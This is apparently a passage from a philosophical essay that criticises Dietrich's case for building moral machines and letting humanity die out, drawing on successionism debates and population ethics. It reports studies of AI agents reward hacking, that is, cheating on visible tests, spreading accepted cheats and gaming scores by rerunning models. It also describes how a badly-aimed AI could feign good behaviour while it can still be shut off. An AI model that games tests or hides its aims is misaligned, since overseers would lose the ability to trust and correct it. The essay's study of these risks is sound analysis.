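Dietrich expected a society of machines to have some bad members and to deal with them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives reason to think this would be hard. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen a teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. A society of such machines could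 therefore catch every offender and still not stop others from learning to cheat. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen none.

The best hope for Dietrich's case is that people can correct machines more easily than they can correct one another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, power seeking and social bias. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training. For all ten faults, the leading method improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

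The repairs reduced the faults but did not eliminate them, and the researchers could work only on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. They did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents doing the repairs also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods they produced, most often by rerunning an unchanged model to get a better score by chance.

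These systems differ from the machine Dietrich describes because they learned from human writing and nobody has shown that they feel sympathy. Their misconduct shows that a machine can lie and cheat without having evolved, but not that a sympathetic machine would. Good results would be equally limited as evidence for Dietrich, because an agent's honesty on a programming task reveals little about how it would act once humans were gone.

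### Knowing before an irreversible step

Dietrich's assurance that the machines "wouldn't kill us" holds only if their builders succeed in making them moral. If his argument for replacing humans is sound, the assurance is uncertain even then, because superior reasoners would presumably discover the argument and agree that humans ought to go. Dietrich does not consider that such machines might refuse to kill anyone but still press people to leave.

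People would have to judge the machines by their conduct, and Bostrom has explained why that could mislead them. A machine with bad aims would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so for a time it would look just like a good one. Some current models already say they suspect they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

People could ask machines they trusted to check more advanced ones. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this might fail even if no machine was trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research involves judgements that are hard to check, and an error that humans and machines both missed could make developers wrongly confident that they had succeeded. Developers who find such an error today can usually withdraw the system, but no human could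 do so after human extinction.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how sure people would need to be. Let H be the value of a future in which humans stay, V the value of one with good successors, and B the value of one with bad successors. Let p be the chance that the successors are good. Leaving then has an expected value of pV + (1 − p)B, which is greater than H only if

p > (H − B)/(V − B).

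Suppose H is 50 and V is 100. If bad successors would make the world worthless, B is 0 and p must be above 0.5. If they would fill it with suffering, so that B is −100, p must be above 0.75. Someone with Dietrich's low opinion of humanity might set H at only 10, which would lower the threshold to 0.1 in the first case but only to 0.55 in the second.

The formula leaves out the option of watching the machines for longer and leaving once people are satisfied. Suppose that a century of watching would settle the question, and that the delay would lower the value of either outcome by 3. People who wait then get V − 3 if the machines turn out good and H − 3 if they turn out bad. Leaving at once is better only if the expected loss from trusting bad machines, (1 − p)(H − B), is less than 3. With H at 50 and B at −100, this raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.98. The threshold is higher because people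 who wait can still leave later, while extinction is irreversible. If bad machines could imitate good ones indefinitely, watching would teach people nothing and the threshold would return to 0.75, but they would be no surer that they had met it.

Dietrich could answer that the loss from delay is far greater than 3, given how many species humans are destroying. That loss would have to be 37.5, or three quarters of the value of the whole human future in this example, to bring the threshold back down to 0.75.

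The calculation also assumes that people who stay can live safely beside bad machines. If the machines were strong enough to take over, building them would already be irreversible, so people would have to be sure the machines would behave well before seeing how they acted.

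## Whether better machines would give humans a duty to die out

Even if people built machines kinder and fairer than any human, Dietrich would still need a reason for humans to die out, because the arrival of someone morally better does not oblige everyone else to leave.

Dietrich's chapter bases this duty on the claim that, once better machines exist, human life would be pointless at best and harmful at worst. But a retired teacher whose old school has hired somebody better can still garden, see her sister and look forward to the summer. Her life would be pointless only if its sole purpose had been to be the best teacher available. The charge of harm is more serious, since people would presumably go on hurting one another and clearing forests. But Dietrich expects the machines to deal with bad machines, and he doesn't say why they couldn't deal with bad people too. They could take a beaten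 child to safety, or close a fishery before the cod ran out.

A person can also want such machines built without wanting humans to die out. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making them could give human lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after their makers died.

In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy reply to Dietrich by name that much about today's humans is worth preserving, and that people should be able to preserve it without the death of anyone now living. They report him as thinking that extinction "would not matter" so long as the machines kept humanity's good side. But Dietrich makes the stronger claim that no outcome would be better, for people or for other species, than building the machines and then dying out, which rules out letting humans stay.

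Their reply also covers only people who are already alive, so it does not apply to an extinction in which everybody lives out a full life and nobody has children. They might not object much to such an extinction, since they grant that humanity's descendants may bear very little resemblance to people today.

The survey also cites Nick Bostrom's point that a civilisation of highly intelligent beings might lack humour, love, games or even consciousness. This counts against the view of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who thought machines should replace people because they would be cleverer. It counts less against Dietrich's view, because he agrees that intelligence is not enough.

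Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes replacing humanity, doubts that humans could live alongside superior beings for long. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that such beings would have no reason to keep people, who would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. That is a good reason not to build successors who judge others by their usefulness. But Dietrich's machines are meant to regard all life with equal favour, so they would presumably make room for people too.

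Steve Torrance's *Machine Ethics and the Idea of a More-Than-Human Moral World* (2011) cites Dietrich's 2007 paper and opens with a passage from the scientist James Lovelock that accepts about half of Dietrich's case. Lovelock compares humanity to Jekyll and Hyde because it can both wreck the Earth and found a magnificent civilisation. He wants people to put the Earth's health before their own and to use technology wisely, but he does not ask them to die out.

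### Making room

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller gives a reason for humans to die out, which Dietrich's case lacks. He does not name Dietrich, and he argues mainly from the machines' well-being, whereas Dietrich argues from their morality. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds with every trait that matters morally and without human vices. But land, energy and materials are limited, and the resources that support a human could support artificial beings with better lives, so each human takes the place of somebody who would have been happier.

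Shiller's main premise is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause addresses what philosophers call the nonidentity problem. A country that burns coal for a century alters who meets whom and when they have children. The people who later suffer from the heat would never have existed under a cleaner policy, so if their lives are worth living, they can't say that the coal made them worse off. Most people still think burning it is wrong. Shiller reasons that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a different set of people, there must be a matching reason to choose a better one, even if the beings who live in it aren't human.

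He is much gentler than Dietrich about how humanity would die out. He rules out force and suicide, and proposes that each generation be smaller than the last or that artificial children take the place of natural ones. He does not want to stop anyone from having a baby. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to die out, and says only that doing so would be "the good and decent thing".

Shiller replies to those who value humans for the variety they add to the world that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This concession brings his position close to coexistence. Suppose that the Earth could support 10 billion humans with a well-being of 5 each, or 100 billion machines with a well-being of 9 each. Replacing all the humans would raise total well-being from 50 billion to 900 billion. Keeping a million humans would use one ten-thousandth of the resources, enough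 for 10 million machines, and so would lower the total by 85 million, or less than 0.01 per cent. Shiller's reasoning therefore supports a far smaller human population, but almost all of the gain could be achieved without human extinction.

Shiller's argument also has a consequence that Dietrich could hardly accept. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would free more resources and end the suffering of wild animals. Dietrich wants machines that "let the rest of the world live in peace". If he used Shiller's argument to support human extinction, he would need to explain why it doesn't also support eradicating other animals.

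### People who will never be born

Both men think the good lives the machines would have are a reason to create them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this idea its best-known form in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), where he favoured making people happy but was neutral about making happy people.

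On such a view, killing takes a life from someone who has one, but if people simply stop having children, the children they might have had never exist, so they lose nothing. This weakens a natural objection to Dietrich, that extinction would deprive billions of future people of their lives. It weakens Shiller's case just as much, because a happy machine that nobody builds is not deprived of anything either.

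The remaining concern is the effect on people already alive. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that causing extinction is wrong only because of what it does to them, including physical suffering and the distress of knowing that everything will end. She was not discussing machines, which might make the ending easier to bear. Shiller expects the last humans to have their artificial progeny for company, and on Danaher's account those progeny could carry on what people cared about. But people who wanted children would still have to go without them.

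Johann Frick agrees with Narveson that people have no duty to create happy lives. In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), he compares having children to making promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but no reason to make more promises just to keep them. Likewise, anyone who builds a conscious machine should see that it lives well, but nobody has to build one.

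In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), however, Frick argues that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, whatever the welfare of future people. He points to its capacities for reasoning, morality, art and science. Dietrich could reply that the machines would have all of these. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) suggests a rejoinder, that valuing a thing means wanting it to last even if something better is available. For example, a family that loves its old dog does not swap it for a healthier one. Cohen allowed that a big enough gain could justify the loss, so Dietrich's argument might still succeed if the machines were as much better than humans as he expects.

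A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining what is wrong with burning the coal. Shiller calls it extreme to hold that people owe little to future generations. Frick's version handles the coal case better because it lets people consider how well the lives they bring about will go.

These views also weaken Dietrich's appeal to animals. He reports that a third of amphibians are at risk within a few years. If everybody stopped having children today, the last people would die about a century from now, long after nearly every frog now alive. The frogs that benefited would be ones not yet born, and which frogs are born depends on whether humans die out. On a strict person-affecting view extended to animals, these frogs' better lives give humans no more reason to die out than the machines' happiness does. Frick's view does give people a reason to stop breeding animals that will live in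 misery, as factory farms do, but people can stop doing that without dying out.

If Dietrich said that losing a species of frog is bad in itself, whether or not any frog is worse off, he would have to say the same of losing *Homo sapiens*. He would then have to argue that one species should die out to save many, and show that fewer people living differently could not save them.

### Taking humanity's side

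Most people who dislike Dietrich's proposal have probably never heard of person-affecting views. They are human and want humans to go on. Bernard Williams defended this attitude in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, so people who care especially about humans are not mistaken about their place in it.

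Williams then imagined the arrival of benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study human history and conclude that human prejudices cannot be reformed, and that things will go better in this part of the universe once people are removed. He thought the question for a human being would then be "Which side are you on?" Dietrich's story is nearly the same, with machines in place of the aliens, though Williams was not writing about him.

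Peter Singer, who has long argued against prejudice in favour of one's own species, replied in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009). He said that people hear the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it is meant to stop them from asking whether their own side is in the right. Dietrich would probably agree, since he traces racism to evolved loyalty to the group, and species loyalty seems to be the same thing on a larger scale. Shiller explicitly lists species alongside sex, subculture and race as objects of bias.

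They are right that loyalty does not excuse everything. But a mother who pays for her own daughter's schooling, and not for a stranger's, need not think the stranger's child matters less. She would still be wrong to steal the other child's fees. If loyalty to humanity works this way, people may want their kind to continue and may spend their own efforts on it, but they may not empty the seas for it. That would justify much of Dietrich's anger at human conduct, but not his remedy.

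People alive now may be able to object to human extinction without appealing to loyalty. The Copernican turn makes each of them matter as much as anyone else, so a machine that had completed it would have to count a couple's wish for a baby and an old man's hope of grandchildren. Dietrich's case for extinction lists the harms humans do to others but omits what people alive now would lose if humanity died out.

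Still, a machine could take these wishes into account and decide against them. Animals far outnumber people, so if the machine added up everybody's interests, those of the animals might outweigh those of humans. If it thought that no one may be sacrificed for a larger total, it wouldn't force humans to die out, though it might try to persuade them. The Copernican turn doesn't settle which of these views is right. Dietrich expects the machines, too, to be puzzled about whether morality depends on ends or acts, so he can't be sure that they would endorse his last step. This objection is an inference from his texts, and no published critic has raised it.

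### Weinberg's Problem

Weinberg's Problem is the one objection that Dietrich answers at length. It starts from his wish that the machines draw no unfair distinctions between beings. He thinks the best way to achieve this is to make them thorough scientific materialists, who see the world as entirely causes, laws and probabilities.

Humans worked their way to that outlook from myth and mystery, but the machines would simply be given it. They would never have believed that the sun was Helios or that thunder was Thor's hammer. They would be able to feel awe but would have no occasion to, and without it they would create no art or profound science. Since they couldn't be cowards, they would never be heroes either. They would spend their time being good and looking after the planet, and according to the objection, that is too little to justify what Dietrich calls "species-cide".

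Weinberg's Problem takes its name from a line in Weinberg's *The First Three Minutes* (1977), which says that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless". Dietrich mentions three minor replies, which he calls "whiny". The objection may exaggerate how far materialism drives out awe, how much meaning depends on awe, or how much art and science depend on it. He sets all three aside because, he argues, Weinberg's Problem is getting worse for humans as their science advances, which suggests that the conflict is real. This also gives him another answer to the objection, that keeping humans won't save wonder if they will one day be as badly off as the machines.

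Dietrich's main reply is that some facts would astonish even a hardened materialist, and that the best examples are the problems of philosophy. The machines would be conscious and unable to explain why. They would feel that they had a self and free will, but would find neither when they looked scientifically. They would notice that Aristotle's biology is obsolete while philosophers still argue with him as they would with a colleague. Following Thomas Nagel, Dietrich traces these puzzles to the ability to see things both from one's own point of view and from nobody's in particular. The machines would have this ability too, and would find versions of the paradox in mathematics, logic and physics. Some would begin to ask why these problems never get solved, and he suggests that "such wondering can turn to wonder".

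Unsolved philosophical problems can inspire awe, but they can also irritate. Many students drop a philosophy course after learning that nobody has solved the problem of free will in two thousand years. In Dietrich's statement of the objection, the machines either dismiss such questions or work on them patiently, and his reply doesn't explain why they would instead feel awe. His reply also depends on the problems staying unsolved. If machines that do better science than people explained consciousness, they would lose one of their main sources of awe.

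Even if Dietrich's reply works, it shows only that the machines would do philosophy. Much art comes from love, grief, jokes and the look of a particular hillside, and Dietrich concedes that the machines perhaps won't marvel at a sunrise. He mentions the loss of love and heroism when he states the objection but does not return to either. He also does not address several things his opponents list, such as dancing, friendship and bringing up children, because his only examples of what is worth saving are art and science.

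He might have done better with the replies he called whiny. Astronomers know that the sun is a fusion reactor, yet some of them still cross the world to watch an eclipse. Weinberg found the universe pointless but kept doing physics. A few lines after the remark that Dietrich quotes, he wrote that the effort to understand the universe lifts human life a little above farce. It is also not obvious that fair-minded machines would have to be materialists. The Quakers who campaigned against slavery were not materialists, and some of slavery's defenders claimed that science supported them.

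### The present dispute

More people now hold views like Dietrich's than in 2011. Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, uses the phrase "Worthy Successor" for an intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion. Kylie Robison attended for Wired and reported in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025) that Faggella denied advocating humanity's destruction and said his group wanted AI to slow down, if anything, until people knew they were heading in the right direction.

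Faggella thinks a successor should be conscious and should keep developing new powers and forms without limit, and discussed both criteria with the writer Robert Wright in an interview for NonZero Newsletter (2026). Neither criterion includes kindness, which is Dietrich's main requirement, so a conqueror could meet both.

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes as a former believer. He summarises Faggella as holding that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species "and then step aside", which is close to Dietrich's conclusion. Shapiro grants that nothing in science or engineering guarantees that humans will always be superior to machines. Dietrich's opponents can grant this too, because being inferior to machines would not give humans a duty to die out.

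Other critics worry about the influence of such ideas. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), calls for a new humanism to oppose them. Torres thinks the word "successionism" obscures a larger group, who reject replacement by separate machines but hope to become digital beings themselves, an outcome in which ordinary humans would still die out. Dietrich falls somewhere between the two camps. His machines would be new creatures but would run on algorithms taken from the human mind, and he calls them *Homo sapiens* 2.0.

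Some of the dispute is about remarks that are hard to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers thought Musk wanted humans replaced, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. A bootloader has nothing left to do once the main program is running, but Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people.

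*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such views spread because they ease the pain of thinking about AI progress and its dangers, by letting people see their replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Dietrich's essay fits this pattern fairly well. It begins with a television programme that listed AI among seven possible causes of the end of human life, and he tells people who worry about this that it would be the best thing that could happen. But a comforting belief may still be true, so his argument has to be answered on its merits.

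By late 2026 the argument had moved to a milder proposal, under which people would survive but an AI would rule them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected this outcome and thought it much better than everyone dying. She objects that it would leave people little room to govern themselves. On 5 December, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reported that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had denied the week before that he or his company supported a handover. Williams argued that Amodei's writings suggest otherwise.

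Teslo's objection also applies to living alongside Dietrich's machines, if they policed human conduct as closely as Dietrich might wish. People could reasonably refuse to build the machines for that reason. But it would be a strange reason to die out once they were built, because extinction would also end human self-government.
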